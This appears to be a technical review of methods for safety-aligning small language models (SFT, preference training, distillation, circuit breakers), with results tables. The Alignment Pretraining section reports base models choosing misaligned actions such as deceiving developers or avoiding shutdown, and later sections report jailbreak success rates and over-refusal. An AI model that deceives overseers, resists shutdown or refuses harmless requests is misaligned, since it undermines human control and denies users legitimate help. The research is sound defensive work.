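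Averaged over the four models, safety scores on attack prompts improved by 41% and helpfulness on those prompts fell by 9%. That drop in helpfulness is not a concern, since a model that stops helping with crimes will score lower. The 4.1% drop on harmless prompts is a fairer estimate of the loss. Training on roughly 70,000 human-labelled pairs, 6 to 11 times as much data, caused a slightly larger loss of 4.8% and left the models less safe. Average scores on four general tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, rose by 2.6%, but such tests would hardly detect evasiveness.

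The 41% is measured against models whose existing safety training Saha and colleagues had first removed by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. A developer who starts from the released Llama or Gemma has much less to gain, and Saha and colleagues warn that results may differ for models that already have safety training. The study does show that the loop works at 1B to 2B parameters, where most other methods are untested. The scorers have 8 and 13 billion parameters, but they only need to run on the developer's hardware, not on the phone.

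### Alignment data in pretraining

A team that trains its own base model can start even earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and other documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high.

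Tice and colleagues gave the models scenarios in which an AI could misbehave, such as by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary model had little preference, while the other strongly preferred the aligned action. On questions whose scenarios had no matching documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out text about AI helped less, with rates of 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second.

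Most of the effect survived later training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the other. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. That tenth would take perhaps 2,000 hours on H100 graphics cards, compared with about 20,000 for a complete run.

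Tice and colleagues call the capability loss minimal. It was at most 4 points on the average of seven tests, which is more than most of the gentle recipes in the *STAR-1* and *RealSafe-R1* sweeps lost on reasoning. Choosing the aligned action in a story about shutdown is also a different behavior from refusing to explain how to make a weapon, and this study doesn't show that one leads to the other. For now, such documents can supplement safety training but not replace it.

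### What to try first

No study has compared all these methods on one small model, and Li's rankings of training algorithms changed with model size. The following order is therefore based mostly on the resources each method needs.

The first recipe to try is SFT with LoRA. A few hundred examples are enough to start, provided they include harmless prompts with proper answers. It is worth trying two or three learning rates, saving a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and keeping the earliest one that reaches the safety target. If the safety score hasn't changed, the run has failed even if the ability scores are good, and the developer should check that the adapter is loaded before raising the learning rate. If a multiple-choice score drops below chance, or IFEval falls by 10 points while MMLU stays the same, the next step is to read the outputs for refusals and broken formats, which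 call for changing the data rather than the algorithm.

Averaging the weights from before and after training can repair some of the capability loss without further training. In Sun and colleagues' SFT run on Llama, it recovered about two thirds of the lost instruction following but lost half of the safety gain. The method is therefore usable only if the averaged model still meets the safety target.

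If the model attempts answers but gets them wrong, the next step is gradient projection. The reference examples should cover the skills the product needs but exclude the test questions. Projection has failed if safety stalls below the target or if a skill outside the reference set declines. Stalled safety suggests that projection protects too much. If the loss on the reference examples rises during training, the protected directions are out of date.

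Reinforcement learning makes sense when no available set of written answers suits the model and the hardware can hold a reward model alongside it. The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while the model refuses more and more harmless prompts. Training can also stall without an error message when every answer in a group earns the same reward, because no answer is then above average and the model has nothing to learn from.

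A loop like Self-MOA is worth building for a 1B or 2B model that still fails on attacks missing from public datasets. Its scores come from the same kind of automatic judges that chose the training data, so the improvement they measure may not be apparent to a different judge or a person reading the answers. Only those who control the base model can use pretraining documents. These documents are not enough if the model picks the right action in the scenarios but still complies with harmful requests.

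## Distilling aligned behaviour from a larger teacher

Several methods in the previous section use larger models to score a small model's answers. A developer with access to a well-aligned larger model can also train the small one to copy it. Developers hope the student will lose less ability this way than through its own safety or preference training, because a teacher's answers and probabilities carry more information than a label marking which of two answers is better.

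The evidence so far doesn't establish that distilling aligned behaviour from a larger teacher protects a small model's abilities. In the closest comparison, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary DPO caused no measurable loss of ability, so there was no loss for distillation to prevent. Where researchers did find large losses, they attribute them to training text that differs too much from what the student would write itself, and a teacher's answers can differ in the same way.

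### Four ways to copy a teacher

Suppose a small model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen Python process, and a larger model explains it properly.

The simplest way to pass on the better behaviour is to train the student to imitate the teacher. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the developer discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest with SFT. Researchers call this sequence-level distillation. It needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a commercial model accessed through an API.

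Teacher-ranked pairs give the student a worse answer as well as a better one. The student or another model writes several answers to each prompt, the teacher picks a better and a worse one, and DPO trains the student on the pair. Some methods skip the ranking and treat the teacher's own answer as better and the student's as worse. Either way, the pair doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was.

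Matching token probabilities gives the student far more detail, because it learns the teacher's whole distribution at each position in a training answer. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models normally need the same vocabulary. Storing a probability for every vocabulary token at every position takes a lot of space, so Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, kept only the teacher's 50 most likely tokens at each position.

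Imitation and token matching usually train the student on text that it didn't write. In use, the student continues its own text, including any mistakes. If it had a 1% chance at each token of writing something unlike the training answers, 87% of its 200-token answers would contain at least one such departure, and it would not have learned from training how to recover.

On-policy distillation addresses this by correcting the student's own outputs. The student generates an answer, the teacher computes probabilities at every position in that answer, and training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities. This repeats with new answers. If the student opens its reply about Python with an apology, the teacher's low probability for that opening makes the student less likely to apologize next time. The method is slow because the student has to generate text and the teacher has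 to run throughout training.

### The KL loss in both directions

Both token matching and on-policy distillation need a measure of the gap between the two models. The usual choice is KL divergence, which also limits drift in RLHF. It has two directions. If $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the student's, they are

$$\text{forward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

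Suppose only three tokens can begin the answer to the Python question, and compare two possible students:

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| "Open" | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| "Sorry" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.43 | 0.23 |

For student A, the forward sum is $0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.45} + 0.39\ln\frac{0.39}{0.35} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.20}$, or about 0.18. The reverse sum is $0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.60} + 0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{0.39} + 0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.01}$, or about 0.43.

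Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability. The teacher almost never produces "Sorry", so student A's loss barely rises even though it produces "Sorry" one time in five. Student B has a higher loss because it gives "Open" too little probability. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so "Sorry" dominates student A's loss, and student B has the lower loss despite its narrow range of openings.

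A small model that can't match its teacher everywhere will have different faults depending on the direction of the KL divergence used in training. Forward KL tends to preserve the teacher's variety but can leave some probability on answers the teacher would never give, while reverse KL tends to remove those answers along with some of the variety. The direction can be chosen separately from the source of the training text, although reverse KL is often used with the student's own answers.

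### Preference distillation at 1 to 3 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues start by training the teacher with DPO. Their main method then uses two copies of it, from before and after that training. For each position in an answer the student has written, they compute an advantage for every candidate token:

$$A(v) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v)}.$$

If DPO raised the teacher's probability for "Use" from 0.30 to 0.60, the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.69. If it lowered the probability for "Sorry" from 0.20 to 0.01, the logarithm is −3.0. Training raises the student's probability for tokens with positive values and lowers it for tokens with negative ones, while an SFT term on example answers protects basic skills. The student learns what preference training changed in the teacher without having to match the teacher's full probability distribution.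 The student writes its answers once, before training begins, so the method is only partly on-policy.

The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the model's answers in short conversations from 1 to 10. The ability score is the model's average across the standard tests in the Open LLM Leaderboard.

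| Llama-3.2-1B | MT-Bench | Ability average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.29 | 42.00 |
| DPO without a teacher | 3.40 | 42.70 |
| Imitating teacher answers | 3.74 | 42.17 |
| Matching token probabilities | 3.40 | 42.53 |
| Advantage-guided distillation | 3.88 | 43.38 |
| Token matching, then advantage-guided | 4.02 | 43.03 |

Advantage-guided distillation improved the preference score much more than DPO did. Ability scores hardly changed under any method. On a second preference dataset, the lowest ability score was a third of a point below the starting model's. The study is therefore good evidence that a teacher can make a 1B model's answers more appealing to a judge, but it can't show that a teacher reduces capability loss, because direct training caused none here.

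The alignment tax that the paper reports in its opening figure refers to MT-Bench scores. After DPO, a 500-million-parameter model scored 0.02 points lower on the ten-point scale, while a 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.34. A change of 0.02 is negligible, and a smaller gain in preference score is not a loss of reasoning or knowledge.

All four routes appear side by side in Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, along with a new method called preference-aligned distillation. In the new method, the student writes four answers to a prompt and the teacher scores each one. The score combines the answer's average log-probability per token with the teacher's choice when it sees all four as a multiple-choice question. The method turns the scores $r$ into a probability for every possible ranking:

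$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\,r_i}}{\sum_{j\ge i} e^{\,r_j}},$$

where $r_1$ is the score of the answer in first place, $r_2$ the score in second place, and so on. (The full formula also multiplies the scores by a constant.) With three answers scoring 2, 1 and 0, the ranking in that order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. If the last answer scored −5, it would almost certainly come last, whatever the order of the other two. Training brings the student's own ranking probabilities closer to the teacher's, so a harmful answer can count as far worse than a merely dull one.

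Gu and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with a 9B teacher and Llama-3.2-3B with an 8B teacher. Arena-Hard measures the share of comparisons in which a 70B judge prefers the model's response.

| Route | Gemma 2B: Arena-Hard | Gemma 2B: GSM8K | Llama 3B: Arena-Hard | Llama 3B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 37.55 | 51.63 | 31.70 | 57.09 |
| Imitating teacher answers | 54.87 | 55.72 | 42.52 | 60.94 |
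| Matching token probabilities | 52.36 | 54.37 | 41.68 | 59.15 |
| Correcting the student's own answers (reverse KL) | 55.75 | 55.26 | 42.21 | 60.35 |
| DPO on teacher-ranked pairs | 57.43 | 57.07 | 44.71 | 61.63 |
| Preference-aligned distillation | 60.00 | 59.29 | 46.73 | 62.24 |

Every route raised the score on GSM8K, a school maths test, which is encouraging but not very informative. GSM8K is the only ability test, and the 60,000 training prompts include mathematical reasoning, so gains on it could hide losses in other skills. Each score also has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is too large to show whether imitation, token matching or on-policy correction works best. The comparison also has no student trained directly, without the teacher, because the teacher ranked the pairs used in the DPO runs.

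Without the multiple-choice score, the Gemma student's gain on AlpacaEval, another test judged by a language model, shrank from 10.1 points to 2.0. The teacher seems to have been much more useful as a judge than as a source of raw probabilities. The method also works when teacher and student have different vocabularies, because it compares whole answers. Replacing the Llama teacher with the 9B Gemma raised the 3B Llama's AlpacaEval score from 33.6 to 52.0.

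### Aligning before or after distillation

Developers often distil first and align the small model afterwards, because aligning a small model takes fewer resources. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for the opposite order. Distillation tends to drop a teacher's rarer behaviours, so the small model may hardly ever produce a behaviour that preference training is meant to encourage. Methods that keep a model close to its starting point then limit how much training can increase that behaviour.

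Suppose a useful behaviour appears in 1 in 20 of the large model's answers and 1 in 10,000 of the distilled model's. RLHF on the distilled model would then have 500 times fewer examples to reward. Raising the probability of one such answer to 50% would also incur a KL penalty of $\beta\ln(0.5/0.0001) = 8.5\beta$, compared with $2.3\beta$ for the large model, though a strong enough reward can outweigh this penalty.

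Cha and Cho's claim that a pair gives almost no learning signal when its preferred answer is very rare needs qualifying for DPO. Every pair starts with the same DPO loss, and its updates towards the preferred answer are initially scaled by the same factor, 0.5. This factor shrinks as the model learns the preference, and it shrinks faster when $\beta$ is larger. If the rejected answer starts out $e^{10}$ times as likely as the preferred one, then by the time the two are equally likely the factor has dropped to 0.27 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to practically zero with $\beta = 1$. A large $\beta$ can therefore stop DPO from ever making the preferred answer the more likely one, while a small $\beta$ leaves a useful signal.

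The language-model experiment used SmolLM2 models with 360 and 135 million parameters, well below the usual range for small models. The researchers either aligned the 360M model and then distilled it into the 135M model, or distilled first and then aligned the 135M model. Aligning first gave higher rewards and less variation across three seeds, with both RLHF and DPO. However, the reward was the probability that another small model assigned to the text, and every text began from the same prompt, "The". The experiment didn't include human preferences, refusals or ability tests, so it provides no evidence about capability loss.

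A result at a more realistic size gives some support for using an aligned teacher. When Gao and colleagues replaced their DPO-trained teacher with one trained only by SFT on the preferred answers, the MT-Bench score of a 1.8B student fell from 4.09 to 3.63. Teams that control their teacher therefore have good reason to align it first. This isn't possible for teams that start from somebody else's distilled model, but the evidence here doesn't show that training such a model directly will fail.

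### The student's own mistakes as bad examples

A common shortcut in preference distillation is to pair the teacher's answer with the student's own failed attempt. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 students of 7B to 72B. They first trained each student to imitate GPT-4o's correct solutions to about 76,000 programming problems. They then used DPO on about 24,000 more problems, keeping GPT-4o's solution as the preferred answer and changing only the source of the rejected one.

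These are the 7B results on 5,000 new problems:

| 7B student | One answer at temperature 0 | Average of four sampled answers | Solved at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 48.9 | 47.9 | 59.8 |
| After imitation | 58.8 | 55.6 | 69.4 |
| DPO, rejected answers from a 0.5B model | 60.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| DPO, student's own answers from before imitation | 58.9 | 54.6 | 68.9 |
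| DPO, student's own answers from after imitation | 58.6 | 52.7 | 69.9 |

When training used the student's latest answers as the bad examples, the student's sampled score fell by 2.9 points. It still solved as many problems at least once, and its score at temperature 0 barely changed. The student could still write the programs, but less reliably when sampling, so the effect on a product depends on the product's temperature setting.

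Model size also seems to matter. The same choice of bad examples lowered the 14B student's score by 2.0 points relative to imitation alone, but changed the 32B and 72B scores by only 0.2 and 0.1 points. This fits the suspicion that poorly chosen preference data harms smaller models more, although the results may come from single training runs.

After imitation training, a student's failed program can be very close to a correct one, so making it less likely risks making its correct parts less likely too. Cai and colleagues found that rejected answers worked better when the student assigned them a lower probability. At 7B, even pairing each rejected program with a different problem did not lower the score, which was 58.6% compared with 58.5% for the original pairs. A 0.5B model can generate suitable rejected programs with about 8% of the compute the 7B model would need.

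On-policy distillation also trains on the student's own answers, but the teacher scores every token, so the correct parts of a faulty program can keep their probability. The study didn't measure safety or preference scores, and it's unclear whether its findings on rejected programs apply to rejected answers to harmful requests.

### Selective safety reasoning

The studies so far concern general preferences or programming. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distils safety into models with 1.5B and 3B parameters. Models are better at spotting disguised harmful requests when they reason before answering, but reasoning about every request would make a model on a phone very slow. EASE therefore trains the model to reason only about suspicious requests.

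In the first phase, the teacher, a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, receives 10,000 harmful prompts, each with the safety policy that applies to it, and generates reasoning and an answer. Llama Guard 3 filters out harmful answers. The student then trains by SFT on the prompts, reasoning and answers, but not the policies, so it has to learn to apply the policies without having them in the prompt.

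The second phase teaches the student when to reason. The researchers give the original small model 10,000 disguised harmful requests and select 1,500 that it answers harmfully. They pair these with the teacher's reasoning to make training examples. They also add 1,000 plainly harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones, with direct answers and no reasoning.

On HellaSwag, the 1.5B model's answers averaged 29 tokens before training, 317 after training to reason about everything, and 31 with EASE. On a phone that generates ten tokens a second, the reasoning would add almost half a minute to each answer. The EASE models reasoned about roughly 80% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, fewer than 5% of the plain ones in StrongReject, and none of the ability questions.

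Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, followed by the average change in points on MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 46.7% | 32.5% |
| Refusals without reasoning | 23.3%, −1.1 | 18.5%, −2.1 | 12.7%, −3.0 |
| Reasoning about every prompt | 11.7%, −0.9 | 11.2%, −0.8 | 11.1%, −0.8 |
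| EASE | 6.9%, −0.3 | 5.4%, −0.3 | 3.4%, −0.7 |

EASE made all three models safer than training on plain refusals did, with smaller capability losses. This is one of the best results available at these sizes, but it doesn't compare distillation with direct training, because the refusal-trained models were also imitating a teacher. They learned from the same harmful prompts and final answers, without the reasoning. EASE also used 1,750 ordinary examples that the refusal training appears to have lacked, which might explain part of its advantage on ability tests.

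The safety scores also have a weakness, because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training answers and evaluated the results. Shi and colleagues don't report a test on harmless prompts that look harmful, where a model trained to treat certain phrasings as signs of harm is most likely to make mistakes.

They also looked for the best teacher, using the 1.5B student and 250 test prompts. Reasoning models taught safety reasoning better than ordinary ones, and smaller reasoning models did better than larger ones, perhaps because a very small student can't follow very sophisticated reasoning. But a 7B teacher was too small. It sometimes gave harmful answers itself and produced worse students even after filtering. The strong result with the 9B Gemma teacher is consistent with these findings because that teacher judged whole answers, and a student can benefit from a judgment without reproducing the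 reasoning behind it.

### Rewriting the training text in the student's own words

Xie and colleagues, whose 7B model lost most of its maths score to blunt refusals, think the main cause was training text unlike the model's own. They therefore have the student rewrite the safety data before standard SFT. For each example, the student is asked to put the reasoning in its own words, and then to express the answer naturally. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter rejects it and keeps the original text.

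| Model and safety data | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: rewritten | Safety: original text | Safety: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| 7B, R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| 7B, *STAR-1* | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| 32B, DirectRefusal | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

Before safety training, the 7B model averaged 57.8 on reasoning and the 32B model averaged 68.4, though the 32B average includes AIME in place of MMLU-Pro. With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered about three quarters of what the 7B model lost and three fifths of what the 32B model lost. In a separate test with 600 examples, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples increased from 0% to 100%.

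The rewritten data made the models slightly less safe, mostly on disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, the 7B model's safety score was 91.2 instead of 98.8, and the 32B model's was 82.0 instead of 91.6. Weaker safety training may therefore account for part of the recovered reasoning, though the drop in safety is hardly large enough to explain a 30-point recovery.

Rewriting brings the text closer to the student's style, but it also turns DirectRefusal's one fixed piece of reasoning into many versions. The benefit could come from this variety, which may keep the model from repeating a stock phrase everywhere, rather than from the style match. Using a different model to rewrite the text would separate the two explanations, since it would add variety without matching the student's style.

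The results for *STAR-1* support the same conclusion. Its answers come from DeepSeek-R1, so it is the clearest case among the three datasets of a student imitating a larger teacher, and rewriting raised the average reasoning score by only 3.4 points. The MATH500 score rose by 10 points, from 54.3 to 64.4, but the MMLU-Pro score fell from 11.0 to 7.6, which lowered the average. A score of 7.6 is below chance, so answers in the wrong format probably distort it.

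Rewriting is still worth trying whenever the training answers come from another model, since it takes only one pass of the student over perhaps 1,000 examples. Small differences between versions shouldn't count for much, because changing "This is" to "Below is" in the rewriting prompt lowered the reasoning average from 48.7 to 46.5. The developer should also test for over-refusal, since Xie and colleagues report figures for it only with the original text.

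### When distillation weakens safety

A student model learns only what its training examples contain, and DeepSeek distilled its R1 models to improve problem-solving rather than refusals. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models and found DeepSeek's distilled family among the three most vulnerable. They conclude that simple distillation of reasoning systematically weakens safety.

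Their individual results are more mixed. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, attacks that added misleading text to the end of a harmful request succeeded 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% after it. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the success rate of a similar attack on another test fell from 16.1% to 9.0%, while a stronger kind of attack succeeded about 37% of the time both before and after. Some of the other distilled models started from pretrained models without instruction tuning, which may have had little safety training to lose. So distilling reasoning can badly damage safety, but it didn't always do so at 8B. None of these results shows what happens when the teacher's examples include refusals.

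Deniz and colleagues report an even larger drop in models built on the same architecture. Adversarial robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6 when distillation used fixed teacher text without on-policy correction. They attribute the drop to a loss of entropy, meaning the student became too certain of its next token. But these tests measure whether a model can still classify sentences after small misleading changes in wording, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Guessing between two or three labels would usually score between 33 and 50, so a score of 2.6 suggests that most answers were unusable, perhaps because the student no longer answered in the required format. The result is a reason to check a distilled model's outputs by hand, but it isn't good evidence that the model became easier to misuse.

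### A direct comparison of the routes

Most of the studies above measured some ability, but their ranges can't be compared directly because the tests and starting models differ. The last column gives changes relative to the model before each study's training.

| Study | Students up to 8B | Measure of alignment | Measure of ability | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1B | Preference scores | Leaderboard average | −0.3 to +1.4 |
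| Gu and colleagues | 2B, 3B | Preference scores | GSM8K | +2.1 to +7.7 |
| Cha and Cho | 135M | Artificial reward | None | Unknown |
| Cai and colleagues | 7B | None | Code and maths | +4.8 to +10.6 (code) |
| Shi and colleagues, EASE | 1.5B, 3B | Safety | Three-test average | −0.7 to −0.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, rewritten data | 7B | Safety | Four-test average | −15.5 to −9.1 |

Testing whether distillation reduces capability less than direct training would require training copies of one student model that differ only in method. A 3B instruction-tuned model would be a sensible choice, with an aligned teacher from the same family so that token matching is possible. Five copies would train on the same few thousand prompts, including harmless ones that look harmful. One would learn without a teacher, from human-written answers and human-ranked pairs. Of the other four, one would imitate the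 teacher's answers, one would train on pairs the teacher ranked, one would match the teacher's token probabilities, and one would learn from the teacher's corrections of its own outputs.

The routes can use the same number of prompts but not the same amount of compute, because on-policy distillation keeps generating new text. The comparison would therefore have to report each route's compute beside its results. Each route would also need its own learning-rate search, with the same number of attempts, since a rate that suits imitation could ruin DPO.

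Equal safety is the hardest condition to meet. The researchers could save checkpoints throughout training and compare the first one from each route that brings attack success below, say, 5% while refusing no more than a set share of harmless prompts. Testing those checkpoints would show how much ability each route loses to reach the same level of safety. If seeds vary by about 1 point, detecting a 2-point difference takes six runs per route by the formula given earlier, or 30 runs in all. Gu and colleagues' 2B student needed about 12 hours on one data-centre card. At a similar rate, the whole experiment would take roughly 370 card-hours, plus extra for the on-policy runs and the search for learning rates.

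Training a sixth version on teacher answers that the student has rewritten would help explain the result. If this version loses as little capability as on-policy distillation does, the benefit comes mainly from training on the student's own words, and a developer can skip the teacher's token-by-token corrections, which take a lot of compute. If on-policy distillation still loses less, the corrections are worth the extra compute.

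## Robustness training that reports almost no capability cost

The methods covered so far mostly teach a model to handle harmful requests that users state plainly. Robustness training also aims to keep the model safe when somebody disguises the request or tampers with the model's internal numerical values. Since 2024, several groups have reported robust models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that lost almost no capability, even though this kind of training has a reputation for making models worse at everything else. Such a result would be very useful to anyone aligning a small model.

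"Almost no loss" can mean that the model lost no capability. It can also mean that the model lost nothing on the tests used, though it may have stopped answering kinds of questions they didn't include. Or it can mean that any loss was too small for the tests to detect, since a drop of a point or two falls within the standard error of a short test. Published scores often support only one of the two weaker claims, but readers easily mistake them for evidence of the first.

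### How circuit breakers work

A language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, for every token at every layer. Refusal training makes a refusal more likely, but the model can still produce the hidden states that lead to a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents representation rerouting, a method intended to make those states unusable.

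The method needs a frozen copy of the original model and a second copy with LoRA adapters. It also needs harmful text, and harmless text whose hidden states should stay as they are. For the harmless set, Zou and colleagues used ordinary conversations and prompts from XSTest, and for Llama-3 they added examples of refusals. If $h_{\text{old}}$ is the original model's hidden state for a piece of text and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the trained copy's, the two losses are

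$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}\|_2 .$$

The rerouting loss applies to harmful text. Suppose the old state is $(3, 4)$. If the new state is $(4, 3)$, the cosine between them is 0.96 and the loss is high. If the new state is $(4, -3)$, the two are perpendicular and the loss is zero, and it stays at zero if the new state moves further away. The retain loss applies to harmless text and measures the distance between the two states, so a move from $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 5)$ gives a loss of 1.

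The weights of the two losses change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} .$$

For Llama-3-8B, $\alpha$ was 10 and training took 150 steps. The rerouting loss therefore started with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with 0. Halfway through, the weights were 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both were 5. Training first disrupted the harmful states and then gave increasing weight to keeping the harmless ones intact. The run took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

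The rerouting loss includes no target text for the model to write instead, so a model whose hidden state has moved to an arbitrary perpendicular direction often writes nonsense. Zou and colleagues accept nonsense as a reply to a harmful request. However, the training could reduce capability on harmless text whose hidden states resemble those of harmful text.

### What the original tests could show

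Zou and colleagues compared their models with the original chat models and with a version of Mistral-7B trained on adversarial prompts. The leaderboard figure is the average score on six standard tests, including HellaSwag and GSM8K, which are also shown separately.

| | Mistral-7B: original | Mistral-7B: adversarially trained | Mistral-7B: circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B: original | Llama-3-8B: circuit breakers |
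|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Leaderboard average | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| HellaSwag | 84.8 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The drop from 7.60 to 6.00, which makes circuit breakers look excellent by comparison, can't be attributed to adversarial training alone. It compares the ordinary Mistral chat model with an adversarially trained Mistral that had otherwise gone through only SFT. The adversarially trained model also scored 4.2 points lower on the leaderboard, mostly because of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where it scored 45.5 and the chat model 66.8. The average gap on the other five tests is 0.8 points.

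With circuit breakers, both models' HellaSwag scores dropped by about 2 points, which contradicts the claim of no loss at all. The test has roughly 10,000 questions, so the standard error of such a difference is about 0.6 points, and the loss is small but probably real. The 0.05-point drop on MT-Bench is too small to interpret. A judge scores 160 answers in that test, so a single answer falling from 9 to 1 would account for the whole drop.

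Five of the six leaderboard tests also couldn't have detected whether a model writes nonsense, because they only compare the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers.

The last row of the table is better evidence on this point because Zou and colleagues checked the circuit-breaker models' replies for incoherent text as well as refusal phrases. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations with GPT-4, the number of unusable replies from Llama-3-8B nearly tripled after training, from about 11 to 31. They point out that Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests, but a developer deciding whether to apply the method needs the comparison with the same model before training.

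### Garbled answers

Few requests in real conversations look dangerous. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested circuit breakers on 1,320 harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard that do look dangerous. They counted refusals and introduced a second measure, the benign garble rate, which is the share of replies that a program classifies as gibberish.

The program first runs a neural classifier and flags a reply if the classifier is more than 85% confident that it is gibberish. It then applies crude checks, which flag a reply if fewer than 8% of its words are common ones such as "the" and "of", if one token makes up more than a quarter of it, or if the same ten characters appear at least 15 times. Replies that look like computer code skip the classifier. The undefended models scored 0%, which is the best sign that the program rarely mistakes normal prose for gibberish.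 Wertheizer and colleagues also read flagged replies and found loops. When asked about writing a story that involves deception, a Mistral model with circuit breakers repeated the word "pink" over and over.

RepBend and CRL, which also appear in the table, are two other methods that move hidden states.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: garbled | Llama-3-8B: refused | Llama-3-8B: MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: garbled | Mistral-7B: refused | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench |
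|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.0% | 6.42 | 0% | 22.1% | 6.38 |
| Circuit breakers | 77.1% | 17.4% | 6.24 | 22.1% | 19.7% | 6.37 |
| RepBend | 0.1% | 75.2% | 6.23 | 10.0% | 32.0% | 6.31 |
| CRL | 28.4% | 64.8% | 6.36 | 33.6% | 39.7% | 4.02 |
| AnchorRep | 0% | 58.3% | 6.53 | 0% | 26.2% | 6.33 |

With circuit breakers, the share of prompts that got a readable answer from Llama-3 fell from 34% to somewhere between 5% and 23%, depending on how many replies counted as both garbled and refused. Refusals also fell, by 49 points, so counting only refusals would make the model look much more helpful. MT-Bench fell by only 0.18 and MMLU by 1.6 points, so the capability tests used showed almost no loss.

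The 77% figure shouldn't be generalized to all circuit breakers, though, because Wertheizer and colleagues trained their own version, which differs from the original. It rerouted the hidden states of layers 18 to 30, while Zou and colleagues chose layers 10 and 20. It also used a different dataset, WildGuardMix, for both harmful and harmless text. The original harmless set included XSTest, whose prompts are similar to those in OR-Bench.

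The choice of harmless text probably matters a lot. In a controlled experiment with their own method on Mistral, Wertheizer and colleagues replaced the XSTest prompts with similar ones from WildGuardMix, and garbling rose from 0% to 29%. The learning rate matters too. The Mistral models garbled 30 to 100% of harmless replies at the researchers' usual rate and none at a quarter of that rate.

An independent result also suggests that other versions of circuit breakers produce less gibberish. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama-3-8B model trained with circuit breakers 200 harmless prompts, half from XSTest and half from OR-Bench. They counted 16.5% of the replies as refusals, a category that included gibberish. The rate on the OR-Bench prompts was therefore at most 33%.

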